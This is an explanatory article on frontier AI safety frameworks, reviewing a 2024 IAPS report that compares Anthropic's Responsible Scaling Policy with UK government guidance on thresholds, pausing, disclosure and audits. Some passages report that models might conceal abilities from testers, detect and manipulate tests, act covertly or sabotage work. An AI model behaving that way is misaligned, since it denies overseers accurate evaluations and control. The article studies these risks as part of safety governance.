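# Bill Anderson-Samways on what frontier AI safety frameworks should contain

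## Who is Bill Anderson-Samways, and what did he and his co-authors examine?

Bill Anderson-Samways is a senior researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that works on the governance of advanced AI. He is the first author of a March 2024 report on frontier AI safety frameworks, the published policies in which AI companies explain how they will find, measure and limit severe risks from their most capable models. The report, *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024), compares the earliest of these frameworks, which the AI company Anthropic had published six months before, with guidance from the UK government. Based on this comparison, it recommends how much risk all companies in the field should accept, when they should alert a government, when they should stop work on a model, and how much outside checking they should allow.

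Anderson-Samways came to AI from climate policy, which he researched at the Social Market Foundation, a think tank in Westminster. He has two Cambridge degrees, one in politics and international relations and one in Anthropocene studies. At the time of the 2024 report he was a research analyst at IAPS. According to IAPS's staff page *Bill Anderson-Samways*, he is now on its Frontier Security team and works on partnerships between government and industry. He spends most of his time, according to the same page, as a contract researcher on AI policy for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, and part of it on secondment to the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models.

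These posts appear to be current. IAPS places the Institute in the Cabinet Office, and the Institute moved there only in July 2026, so IAPS must have revised the page since then. The reorganisation that moved it, described in the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet, also broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The 2024 report used DSIT's guidance as its benchmark, and its authors hoped DSIT would be one of the bodies that eventually set standards for the industry.

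### Anthropic's policy of September 2023

The idea of a safety framework came from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) defines these frameworks as protocols for keeping the risks of developing and releasing the most advanced systems at an acceptable level. A company writes down in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, and what protections it must have ready before it builds or releases such a model. METR later counted twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025.

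Anthropic (2023) published the first framework, version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), on 19 September 2023. Anderson-Samways and his co-authors assessed this version, which Anthropic has since replaced. A second version followed in October 2024 and a third in February 2026, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes as a substantial update. The company had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts the safety levels that were central to the original policy in an appendix.

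The 2023 policy covered only catastrophic risks. Anthropic defined these as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Because the model had to cause the harm directly, the policy left out slower social harms to which AI contributes. It also left out bias and misinformation, which Anthropic said it handled elsewhere. The company saw two main routes to catastrophe. People might misuse a model, for instance to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or a model might act on its own, copying itself and behaving in ways that neither its makers nor its users intended.

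Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories follow when handling dangerous organisms. Each level keeps the protections of the level below and adds its own.

| Level | What the model can do | Containment: protections for holding the model | Deployment: protections for using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously nothing catastrophic (a chess program, a language model from 2018) | None | None |
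| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous ability, such as information on bioweapons that is too unreliable to be useful | Security against opportunistic thieves; tests for signs of ASL-3 | Usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests, a channel for reporting faults |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with sources such as search engines, or shows low-level autonomy | Security that should stop most criminals and make theft expensive even for a state; tests for signs of ASL-4 | Attack testing by leading experts, automatic detection of misuse, fast repair of weaknesses |
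| ASL-4 | Undefined in 2023; Anthropic's early guess included AI becoming the main source of national security risk in some field | Undefined | Undefined |

Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, in ASL-2. The company acknowledged that the analogy with biosafety fails above that level, because the pathogens in the highest biosafety level exist, whereas nobody had yet built an ASL-3 model. Anthropic therefore promised to define each level before training models of the level below it, and compared this to "building the airplane while flying it".

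Containment and deployment have separate columns because they address two kinds of danger. A model can do harm even if it is never sold, because someone may steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or it may escape during internal use. Anthropic therefore required containment measures before training the model, and deployment measures before its own staff or customers could use it.

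A set of tests determined a model's level. Anthropic committed to testing for the next level's abilities every three months, and also each time "effective compute" had grown fourfold. (Effective compute is roughly the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods.) It designed the tests to give a warning before a model reached the next level, with a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective compute. Because this margin was wider than the fourfold gap between tests, a model that triggered the warning should not yet have had the next level's dangerous abilities.

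Anthropic set a concrete threshold for autonomy. It listed five sample tasks, each of which would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. They included writing a program that spreads by itself across poorly protected computers, and retraining a freely available language model to insult anyone who asked its birthday but otherwise behave normally. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, and it reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks. Anthropic had no comparable test for misuse. It planned to start with biology by identifying the likely attacks, deciding which abilities would make them significantly more likely, and then building tests for those abilities. Until that work was done, the misuse thresholds referred only to "substantially" increased risk. Anderson-Samways and colleagues later aimed most of their criticism at these thresholds.

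The tests also disregarded a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic counted a model as ASL-3 if it could do the dangerous thing after further work costing less than 1% of the original training, because Anthropic reasoned that a thief could remove the refusals for about that price. In the 2024 report's terms, the levels track pre-mitigation risk, which is the risk a model would pose before anyone applies safeguards. A company can therefore have an ASL-3 model on the market and still regard it as safe to use because of its safeguards.

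If a model triggered a test before the next level's containment was ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If it concluded that the test had been too cautious, it could write a better one, amend the policy and resume training. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the protections were in place. If the model had already passed that level, the company would lock down the weights, and senior executives would consider deleting them. Announcing the policy, Anthropic (2023) argued that this gave it a commercial reason to solve safety problems, because solving them would allow it to resume scaling. Enforcement was internal. The board had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and a Responsible Scaling Officer reported to both every quarter.

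### The government's list

Five weeks later, on 27 October 2023, the British government published the document used as the yardstick, days before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists safety practices for the companies at the forefront of AI. It covers nine areas, including security, vulnerability reporting, labelling AI-generated material and auditing training data. The first is "responsible capability scaling", the government's generic name for what Anthropic had just done.

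DSIT divided that area into seven groups of practices. It suggested that companies assess a model's risks before developing or releasing it and keep monitoring them afterwards; decide in advance what level of risk they will not exceed; attach specific protections to each threshold; adapt those protections to the model's stage, from continued training to irreversible release; prepare to pause; share their methods with governments and other companies; and set up internal accountability and external verification. Anderson-Samways and colleagues worked from the narrower practices within these groups, of which they counted 27. Some are demanding, such as basing each threshold on observations specific enough that different people with the same information would agree whether a model had met it. DSIT conceded that the science of testing was too young for any fixed set of observations to catch every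 risk.

None of this was binding. The government called the document a "potential menu", declined to recommend any particular combination of practices, and warned that some might prove unworkable or undesirable. Anthropic broke no rule where its policy fell short, and it wrote that policy before the document existed.

Another problem with the comparison is that the two documents are closely related. DSIT compiled its list partly from what leading companies were already doing and from ideas circulating among researchers. Anthropic credited METR (then called ARC Evals) and emerging policy proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States. Agreement between the documents is therefore weak evidence that either is right. The disagreements are more informative, because they show where Anthropic did less than others in the same discussion thought worth asking for.

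### Choosing seven practices out of 27

Anderson-Samways and colleagues considered the DSIT list the most detailed guidance then available from an authoritative source, but they did not weigh all of it equally. Working independently, each researcher picked the six practices that seemed essential, meaning that without any one of them a policy would fail to reduce catastrophic risk significantly. The group then compared picks, argued over the main disagreements and kept the practices that at least half of its members thought essential. Eight survived. Two of these concerned risk thresholds, and the authors treated them together, which leaves seven:

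1. Assess the risks of each model rigorously. Otherwise nobody can say which level it belongs to, or whether the safeguards have worked.
2. Monitor models during development and after release. A model may leak before it is finished, and new dangers can appear once people retrain it or connect it to other tools.
3. Set risk thresholds, keep refining them, and define them sharply enough that one can tell when a model has crossed.
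4. Take the next step in development or release only if the protections promised for that threshold are in place.
5. Tell the relevant government authorities when a model reaches a threshold, since some risks, catastrophic misuse above all, need a government's help to contain.
6. Prepare to pause training, or to restrict access to a released model, in case a threshold arrives before the protections do.
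7. Let outsiders verify that the company is following its own policy.

This is a reasonable way to narrow a long list, and the authors are open about it, but it is still a small panel voting on its own criterion. The report has five named authors (Anderson-Samways, Shaun Ee, Joe O'Brien, Marie Buhl and Zoe Williams), but its description of the method mentions four researchers. With four people choosing, "at least half" means at least two. The report explains why each practice made the list but gives no tally, so readers cannot tell which choices were unanimous and which were marginal. Nobody could have tested the criterion in early 2024 either, because no company had yet had a model that its policy classed as seriously dangerous.

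The choice also affected how Anthropic was assessed. The practices left out include setting early-warning thresholds below the dangerous ones, making named individuals accountable for key decisions, and reassessing the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Anthropic had taken steps on the first two, with its sixfold margin and its Responsible Scaling Officer, and a different panel might have given it credit for both. The criterion also identifies only necessary practices, so a company could follow all seven and still have a policy that fails.

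The authors judged how far Anthropic's policy followed each practice and described the result without giving scores. They compared this with an earlier review from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which had graded several companies against the government's full list and rated Anthropic best on responsible scaling. They chose Anthropic partly because of that rating, but also because its policy was the first of its kind and they wanted a text with commitments definite enough to criticise. They said they had no wish to single the company out. OpenAI had published a comparable document, the Preparedness Framework, by the time the report appeared, but the authors mention it only in passing. Because the report assessed only one company's policy, it cannot show that other companies shared Anthropic's faults. Its advice to them assumes that they probably had the same gaps as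 the leader.

Anderson-Samways and colleagues judged Anthropic's policy "a commendable first step", with gaps. They thought Anthropic strongest on the fourth and sixth practices, and urged other companies to copy both. It had tied its protections to results, so that work on a risk had to continue until the risk had fallen, and it had promised to plan its finances around a possible pause. They approved of its combination of forecasts and tests, but warned that tests can understate what a model can do. They found its monitoring decent during training but limited after release. They thought Anthropic weakest on the remaining three practices. Its thresholds were too vague to verify and probably too high compared with the limits other industries place on accidents with many deaths. The policy provided for consulting governments only in an extreme emergency, and it left external audits until ASL-4,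 a level that Anthropic had not yet defined.

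## How precise and how low should a company's risk thresholds be?

Anderson-Samways and colleagues objected to two phrases in Anthropic's 2023 policy: the "substantial" increase in misuse risk that put a model in ASL-3, and the tentative ASL-4 line, at which AI would become the "primary source" of risk in a major area such as biological weapons. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A threshold works only if different experts with the same evidence would agree on whether a model had crossed it.
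2. Experts could easily disagree about what counts as a "substantial" increase or a "primary source".
3. Other industries that could cause catastrophes set numerical limits on how often an accident with many deaths may happen.
4. AI companies should therefore set numerical limits too, and make them about as strict.

The complaint about vagueness is hard to dispute. The authors took "primary source" to mean that AI adds as much risk as everything else in that field combined. Another reader could take it to mean the largest single source, which AI might become while causing well under half of the total risk. The appeal to other industries needs more scrutiny.

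### What other industries tolerate

Regulators often treat "societal risk", the risk that a single event kills many people, more strictly than the risk of isolated deaths. Anderson-Samways and colleagues explain that isolated deaths are often harder to prevent, whereas a disaster that kills many people usually points to a serious safety failure. A societal risk tolerance is the highest yearly frequency of such disasters that a regulator or industry accepts.

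The authors took their figures from a 2016 survey by Stephanie Flamberg and others, who had collected risk limits from many countries for the American pipeline industry. For accidents with 1,000 or more deaths, the maximum tolerances ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion per year. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set the loosest of these in 1991. The Czech Republic applies the strictest to hazardous facilities, although the authors note that many may be unable to meet it. Regulators often add a "broadly acceptable" level, generally 100 times lower than the maximum. *General Knowledge* (Rose, Flamberg and colleagues, 2016), a presentation of the survey, explains how the two levels work. Above the maximum, a company must reduce the risk in all but extraordinary circumstances. Below the broadly acceptable level, it doesn't have to do anything more. In between, it should keep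 reducing the risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Anderson-Samways and colleagues "tentatively" suggested that companies place their ASL-4 threshold within the range of maximum tolerances and their ASL-3 threshold 100 times lower. A company that chose 1 in 10,000 per year for ASL-4 would start ASL-3 at 1 in a million per year.

Larger disasters would have lower frequency limits. Safety engineers express this with an F-N curve, which plots a number of deaths (N) against the yearly frequency (F) of accidents that kill at least that many people. On a proportional curve, a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for 1,000 deaths becomes 1 in 100,000 for 10,000 deaths and 1 in 10 million for a million deaths. Dutch regulators use a steeper curve, on which the permitted frequency falls a hundredfold each time the death toll rises tenfold. From the same starting point, that curve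 would allow a million-death accident only once in 10 billion years.

The authors also wanted separate thresholds for different dangers. A "significant" increase in cyber misuse could look very different from a "significant" increase in biological misuse, and would call for different protections. They did not expect any company to produce a complete list at once, so they suggested publishing a plan with deadlines for assessing each field. Some risks are hard to quantify even with expert judgement, so they recommended using qualitative thresholds alongside the numerical ones.

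Taking the figures from industry has two problems. First, the range is so wide that two companies could both follow the advice and choose ASL-4 thresholds that differ by a factor of a million, so the proposal does not settle how low the limit should be. Second, the numbers were offered as very early recommendations, in the hope that a standard-setting body would eventually set them.

Industrial practice is also less uniform than the argument implies. Britain and the Netherlands pioneered these criteria, and according to Rose and colleagues most of the other countries in the survey adapted theirs from those two, so the agreement among regulators is partly imitation. In 1993 the Dutch government abandoned the "broadly acceptable" level, on which Anderson-Samways and colleagues based their ASL-3 threshold, because it wanted companies to keep reducing risks that were already below the maximum.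 Of the 24 pipeline companies that answered the survey, only nine had defined an intolerable level of risk, and they mostly used scores or risk matrices to do so. Companies cited missing historical data, legal concerns and a lack of expertise among the obstacles. Some regulators have long used numerical tolerances, but the survey does not show that companies commonly adopt them on their own.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

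A relative threshold compares the risk from AI with the risk that exists without it. An absolute threshold limits the risk that AI adds, regardless of other risks. Anderson-Samways and colleagues read Anthropic's ASL-4 line as a relative threshold, which a model would cross when AI risk equalled the non-AI baseline. They recommended using only absolute thresholds.

How lax the relative version could be depends on the baseline risk. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) puts the chance of a biological warfare disaster with thousands to tens of thousands of deaths at 1% per year. The 2024 report cites this as "above 1%", which slightly overstates it. On that baseline, AI could add a 1-in-100 yearly risk of catastrophe, 100 times the loosest maximum in the industrial survey, before triggering ASL-4.

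If AI adds a risk of 2 in 10,000 per year to this baseline, the total rises from 1% to 1.02%, a relative increase of only 2%. AI would have to become 50 times more dangerous to match the baseline. Yet it already adds twice the risk that an absolute limit of 1 in 10,000 allows.

A relative threshold also changes with the baseline. In the report's example, advances in biotechnology raise the non-AI risk to 10% per year, and AI risk must then also reach 10% before ASL-4 applies. If better controls on biology reduced the baseline far enough, a model could enter ASL-4 even though the danger from AI had not changed. The table applies both kinds of threshold to three invented cases.

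| Yearly risk without AI | Yearly risk that AI adds | Has AI matched the baseline? | Has AI added more than 1 in 10,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 in 10,000 | No | Yes, twice the limit |
| 10 in 100 | 5 in 100 | No | Yes, 500 times the limit |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 in 100,000 | Yes | No, half the limit |

The authors also worried that unscrupulous companies would pick whichever baseline suited them. The bioweapons estimate shows how easy this would be. Millett and Snyder-Beattie counted 18 actual or possible uses of biological weapons by states in 85 years, or about 20% per year. They halved this because many of the cases fell in rare wars between great powers, and then assigned 1% to the worst events. Their evidence on severity included one Japanese attack in China that led to an estimated 30,000 deaths, and an anthrax epidemic with more than 17,000 cases that nobody has confirmed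 was deliberate. Elsewhere in the article, they use a statistical pattern from past terrorism, in which attacks with over 1,000 casualties are about 30 times rarer than attacks that kill one person. Combined with their assumption of one attack per year, this implies a baseline of about 3%. A company that chose this higher figure could add three times as much risk under a relative threshold. Millett and Snyder-Beattie were open about this uncertainty and offered their numbers only for order-of-magnitude comparisons.

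However, relative thresholds can be strict. Rose and colleagues report that the US Department of Energy aims to keep the risk of sudden death for people living near its nuclear facilities below 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. Applied to a 1-in-100 bioweapons baseline, the same fraction would limit the risk from AI to 1 in 100,000 per year, ten times stricter than the absolute limit in the example. Much of the problem with Anthropic's threshold was that it set the fraction at 100%. The better argument for absolute thresholds is that the baseline moves, since biological catastrophes are too rare to give as stable a comparison as ordinary accidents do.

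An absolute threshold still requires someone to judge what AI caused. Anderson-Samways and colleagues defined it as risk above a baseline, such as a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe that would have been impossible without AI. Nobody could measure this by subtracting one total from another, since the gap between a 1% and a 3% baseline is 200 times the limit. Analysts would have to estimate AI's contribution directly, by working through particular routes to an attack. The word "impossible" also excludes an important case, in which AI makes a skilled group ten times more likely to succeed at an attack it could already carry out.

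### Can anyone check a number this small?

A numerical threshold was meant to let different experts reach the same answer, but they cannot get that answer from accident records when events are this rare. Showing with 95% confidence that the yearly rate was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe. Showing that it was below the Czech limit would take longer than the age of the universe. Engineers face the same problem with chemical plants, but they can estimate the risk from the failure rates of individual parts and from records of smaller accidents, and AI companies have much less data of this kind.

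Risk estimates would have to rely largely on expert judgement, and two experts who disagree about whether an increase is "substantial" may also disagree about whether a risk is 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 50,000. Anderson-Samways and colleagues conceded that very low probabilities are hard to measure, but their main remedy is to use qualitative thresholds, which bring back the kind of wording they had criticised.

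Quantitative criteria still have advantages. According to Rose and colleagues, they let a company add up risks from different sources, compare the cost-effectiveness of safeguards, and deal with rare but severe events. Two dangers in the same qualitative category may differ greatly in size. Numbers also make disagreements visible, whereas two experts who both say "substantial" may not notice that their estimates differ tenfold.

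The same presentation lists the drawbacks. Numbers can look more precise than the inputs warrant, and may hide the assumptions behind them. Estimates of societal risk can vary widely depending on those assumptions. A numerical maximum can also discourage companies from doing more than the minimum, unless regulators require them to keep reducing risk where practical. Millett and Snyder-Beattie add that the less certain a very low estimate is, the more likely the true risk is higher. For example, if there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that an analysis contains a serious mistake, its conclusion that the risk is 1 in 10 billion offers little reassurance.

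A threshold can be easy to check but set at the wrong level. Anthropic's 2023 test for autonomy was much more precise than its misuse thresholds, but Anderson-Samways and colleagues observed that the result was hard to translate into a level of societal risk. In October 2024 Anthropic concluded that abilities at that level did not warrant ASL-3 protections, and it downgraded the test to a "checkpoint" that prompted further study.

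The proposal is most convincing if the two kinds of threshold serve different purposes. A company would use a probability to decide how much danger is too much, then choose capability tests that indicate when a model might exceed that limit. Anderson-Samways and colleagues asked companies to link their tests to societal risk tolerances in this way, but did not show how. Making the link is the hard part, because someone must estimate how many people would try to use a model for an attack, how much it would help them, and how often they would succeed.

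### What would the limit apply to?

The 2024 report applies its thresholds to pre-mitigation risk, whereas industrial tolerances generally concern plants running with their safeguards in place. The HSE's 1991 limit, for example, came from a study of Canvey Island, a petrochemical complex in Essex, and Rose and colleagues note that the risks in that study took safety measures into account. A chemical plant without its alarms, relief valves and containment walls would fail almost any of these limits. Using the same numbers for an unprotected AI model is therefore much stricter than industrial practice.

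The 2024 proposal also uses the maximum to decide when a model needs stronger protections, whereas in industry it marks a risk that people should not have to live with. This makes sense because a company has to know how dangerous a model is before it can choose safeguards. But the proposal gives no figure for how much risk may remain once the safeguards are working, which is the risk the public would bear. OpenAI had treated the two questions separately in its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023. A model's risk score before safeguards determined how well the company had to protect it from theft, and its score after safeguards determined whether the company could release it.

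The paper applies the limit to each model separately, so a model enters ASL-4 if its own pre-mitigation risk exceeds the threshold. It proposes no cap on the combined risk from a company's models or from the whole industry. If each of the twelve companies with a published framework kept one model just below 1 in 10,000 per year, together they could add about 12 in 10,000 per year without any model reaching ASL-4. Separate limits for biological and cyber misuse would raise the permitted total further, unless the company also capped the sum.

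British regulators have faced a similar problem with hazardous sites close together. Anderson-Samways and colleagues write that the HSE later made its 1991 limit ten times stricter, but Rose and colleagues report that in 2008 the HSE set one limit for groups of sites and another, ten times stricter, for a single site. The limit for groups allows an accident with 50 deaths once in 500 years, which on a proportional curve is the same as the 1991 limit of 500 deaths once in 5,000 years. The British precedent for 1,000 deaths is therefore 1 in 10,000 per year for a group of sites and 1 in 100,000 per year for a single site. A limit on a single model looks more like the limit for a single site, which would make the loosest figure in the 2024 proposal ten times too high.

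The tolerances in the 2024 report have another gap because they count only deaths. Anthropic's 2023 definition of catastrophe included hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack could do that much damage without killing 1,000 people, and the tolerances would not cover it. A separate cyber threshold would need to limit economic damage as well as deaths.

### How companies define their thresholds now

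Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all define their thresholds by what a model can do. None of them attaches a yearly probability of catastrophe.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. For the higher threshold, Anthropic suggests measuring the model's effect against a world with only the best AI of 2023. This baseline doesn't rise as AI improves, which answers part of the 2024 criticism. The policy is less detailed elsewhere and has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

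Anthropic's most numerical threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A model can cross it if the company sees or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and if automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. Although the threshold includes a number, Anthropic had to revise it in April and again in July 2026, and says it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Deciding how much of the speed-up comes from AI requires the same kind of causal judgement as deciding how much risk AI adds to a baseline.

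Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It acknowledges that developers may therefore differ greatly over what counts as good risk assessment, which was the original objection to its 2023 wording. It has moved towards assessing absolute risk in one respect. In its regular risk reports, it must analyse the risk that remains after safeguards and acknowledge when that risk is significant in absolute terms, even if rival models make its own contribution look small.

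OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability levels. A "High" model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" model could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. When OpenAI later announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, it relied on both test results and expert assessments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes the assessment as "holistic" and lists "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers as one sign of dangerous cyber ability. Experts could disagree about what that phrase means, much as they could about "substantial".

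Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to the structure that Anderson-Samways and colleagues proposed, but it does not use their numbers. Its "critical capability levels" are the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route. In April 2026 the company added lower "tracked" levels for some significant but less severe risks. The framework treats biological and other weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation separately, and assesses risk before and after safeguards.

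Google DeepMind then decides whether the remaining risk is "acceptable", and concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Among other things, it considers whether other companies have already released similarly capable models with few safeguards. If they have, Google DeepMind reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. The baseline can therefore move again, because it now includes other companies' AI. Each developer could correctly judge that its own model adds little risk while the industry's total risk kept rising.

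## What should a company do when a threshold is crossed, and who should check?

A company has to find out when a model crosses one of its thresholds. Anderson-Samways and colleagues advised companies to combine tests of their current models with forecasts of what later models will be able to do, as Anthropic had done in 2023. Tests give firmer evidence than forecasts, but a company that relies on tests alone learns about a dangerous ability only once a model has it. A good forecast gives the company time to prepare, though forecasting AI is difficult.

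Anthropic has since written its threshold for automated AI research so that an expected doubling in the pace of progress counts as well as an observed one (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026). On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

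### What tests can miss

Tests can understate a model's abilities because they show some of what it can do, not the most it can do. Small changes in how a tester asks can raise the score. Anderson-Samways and colleagues cite research in which a language model performed better when offered a $300,000 tip, and other work in which models improved greatly when prompted to reason in steps. A model that fails a test may therefore still have the ability being tested.

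The authors also worried that future models might conceal their abilities from testers. Anthropic expects to keep the risk of sabotage by its models low, but says it cannot guarantee this for a technology that may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as limitations that models may recognise tests more often, and be better at acting covertly, than the company believes.

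The 2024 report suggests estimating the chance of concealment separately and combining it with the test result. Suppose a model shows no dangerous ability in testing. An analyst thinks there is a 2% chance that the tests missed the ability by accident, and a 10% chance that the model is concealing what it can do. If it is concealing something, the test result is uninformative, and the analyst has to use an earlier forecast of, say, 40%. The overall chance that the model has the ability is then 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40%, or about 6%, most of which comes from the possibility of concealment. The report treats the two estimates as independent, which probably makes the total too low, since a model with dangerous abilities is also more likely to be good at concealment.

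No company could fill in these numbers with much confidence. The paper therefore recommended that companies and governments pay for tests of deception itself and for research into how models work internally. It argued that without such tools, it might be nearly impossible to make the "affirmative case" for safety that Anthropic had tentatively planned to require at ASL-4.

### Monitoring

Testers cannot anticipate everything that customers will do with a model, so the company also has to monitor it after release. In 2023 Anthropic promised software that would detect attempts to cause harm, steal model weights or interfere with training. Anderson-Samways and colleagues approved of this but wanted people involved as well. They pointed to the security operations centres of large companies, where staff watch for cyberattacks around the clock, often by handing over to an office in another time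 zone. They did not explain how people and software would divide the work. Presumably software would flag suspicious cases for people to investigate, because people could read only a small fraction of the conversations on a popular AI service.

Anthropic's newer promises include monitoring inside the company. At the threshold for automated research, it promises to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems. The change makes sense because a model can do damage inside the company before any customer has used it. But it also means that AI systems monitor other AI systems, which strengthens the 2024 argument for human involvement.

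### Safeguards that have to work

A company that promises only to run attack tests keeps its promise by running them, even if the attacks succeed. Anderson-Samways and colleagues wanted companies to promise results instead, as Anthropic did in 2023, and to keep working on a risk until it fell below a stated target.

The current policy contains both kinds of promise. In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic asks for results. A developer whose model crosses the lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model, though someone still has to decide what makes an argument strong.

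Anthropic's plans for itself mostly specify measures rather than results. For models that could replace rare weapons specialists, it thinks the industry should be able to resist even well-funded attackers, but it promises only to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 protections to a wider range of uses. At the threshold for automated research, it promises to complete ambitious security research projects, which may or may not make its models secure. It also promises one result at that threshold, which is that its internal testers will become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its public bug bounty programme combined.

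### The cost of pausing alone

Pausing training or restricting access to a model is expensive, and a company that has not prepared for the expense will be tempted to carry on. Anderson-Samways and colleagues suggested that companies use their service-level agreements, the contracts that promise customers a service will be available, to warn that an emergency pause might happen. Customers could then arrange a substitute.

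The larger problem is that the substitute might well be a rival's model. If the rival is less careful than the company that paused, the pause may do little for safety. The authors proposed that a company whose model crosses an important threshold should tell its competitors, who might then pause their own training to check whether they had crossed it too. They did not say why a competitor would agree to pause when it could take the customers instead.

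Anthropic cited a similar problem in 2026 when it gave up the promise, made in earlier versions of its policy, to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now argues that if one developer stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says it cannot follow its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It has instead made commitments that apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

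This removes much of what the 2024 report praised most. Anthropic's argument has some force, because a pause by one company does little if others soon build the same model. But Anthropic also says that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it weakened the promise before anyone had tested it. If every company adopts a conditional promise, each can wait for the others. The promise also depends on how much the company knows about its rivals, and no company can be confident that its competitors have safeguards in place unless somebody independent has checked.

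### Telling the government

Anthropic's first policy provided for consulting governments in a very specific emergency, in which a reckless developer, such as a rogue state, was about to cause a global catastrophe and Anthropic was considering loosening its own restrictions to help stop it. Anderson-Samways and colleagues wanted a much earlier and broader duty. They thought companies should send the relevant agencies all their test results and risk assessments above a set threshold, and suggested ASL-3 or ASL-4 as that threshold.

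They left the details to a later IAPS paper, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, June 2024). Anderson-Samways is the fourth of its six authors. The paper proposes that AI developers, US government agencies and other companies share early warnings of "dual-use" capabilities, which could threaten public safety but may also help defenders. The warnings would pass through a central clearinghouse.

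Three of the other authors, Jam Kraprayoon, Joe O'Brien and Shaun Ee, filled in how this might work in a policy memo without Anderson-Samways. According to IAPS's *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, the scheme would have three steps:

1. Congress would require developers of advanced models to report their test results for dual-use capabilities, and other information critical to safety, to the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce.
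2. The Bureau would sort the reports by urgency and pass them to those who needed them.
3. For each type of threat, a designated agency would lead a working group of officials, companies and civil society organisations to reduce the danger.

The Federation of American Scientists memo borrows from "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" in cybersecurity. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, so the maker has time to repair it before the public hears about it. The comparison works less well for AI models because the developer often cannot repair the problem alone. If a model makes it easier to design a pathogen, public health officials or companies that sell synthetic DNA may be the ones who need time to prepare. A private report to the developer would not help them, so the scheme needs a clearinghouse.

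It is debatable whether a company should wait until a threshold is crossed before reporting a dangerous capability. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues that developers should share early signs of such a capability as soon as they find them, before they release the model. This would give defenders more time, but it would also produce more false alarms and spread more sensitive information. Developers might also look less hard for early signs if they had to report every one.

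Biology, the example that the 2024 report used most, still lacks such a system. War on the Rocks, an American national security publication, reports that industry and government have fairly developed arrangements for sharing information about cyberattacks but no established ones for biological risks. Laws in the EU and the United States now require some reporting. Anthropic has also promised that if its models can replace rare weapons specialists, it will identify the most worrying routes to an attack and send policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them. Governments could use these recommendations to prepare for a type of threat, but they are not alerts that a particular model has crossed a threshold.

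### Checking the results as well as the methods

In 2023, Anthropic planned to begin external audits at ASL-4. Below that level, it planned to consult outside experts when designing its tests for misuse, but did not promise to let anyone verify the results. Anderson-Samways and colleagues wanted auditors to check individual results starting at ASL-3, because that level already meant a substantial increase in risk.

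A well-designed test can still lead a company to the wrong conclusion. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in an Anthropic risk report, which relied partly on a survey of how people used Anthropic's model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the wording and coarseness of its questions, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. An auditor who had approved only the idea of a survey would have missed these problems.

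The 2024 report supports its advice by comparing AI with aviation, where aircraft manufacturers inspect their suppliers and government authorities are supposed to inspect the manufacturers. It attributes the blowout of a panel on an Alaska Airlines plane in January 2024 to failures in these checks. The example is odd, because aviation already had the outside inspections that the report recommends for AI. It is better evidence that inspections have to be competent. Aviation inspectors also have legal powers and detailed specifications to check against, whereas AI evaluators depend on the company's permission and often disagree about what to measure.

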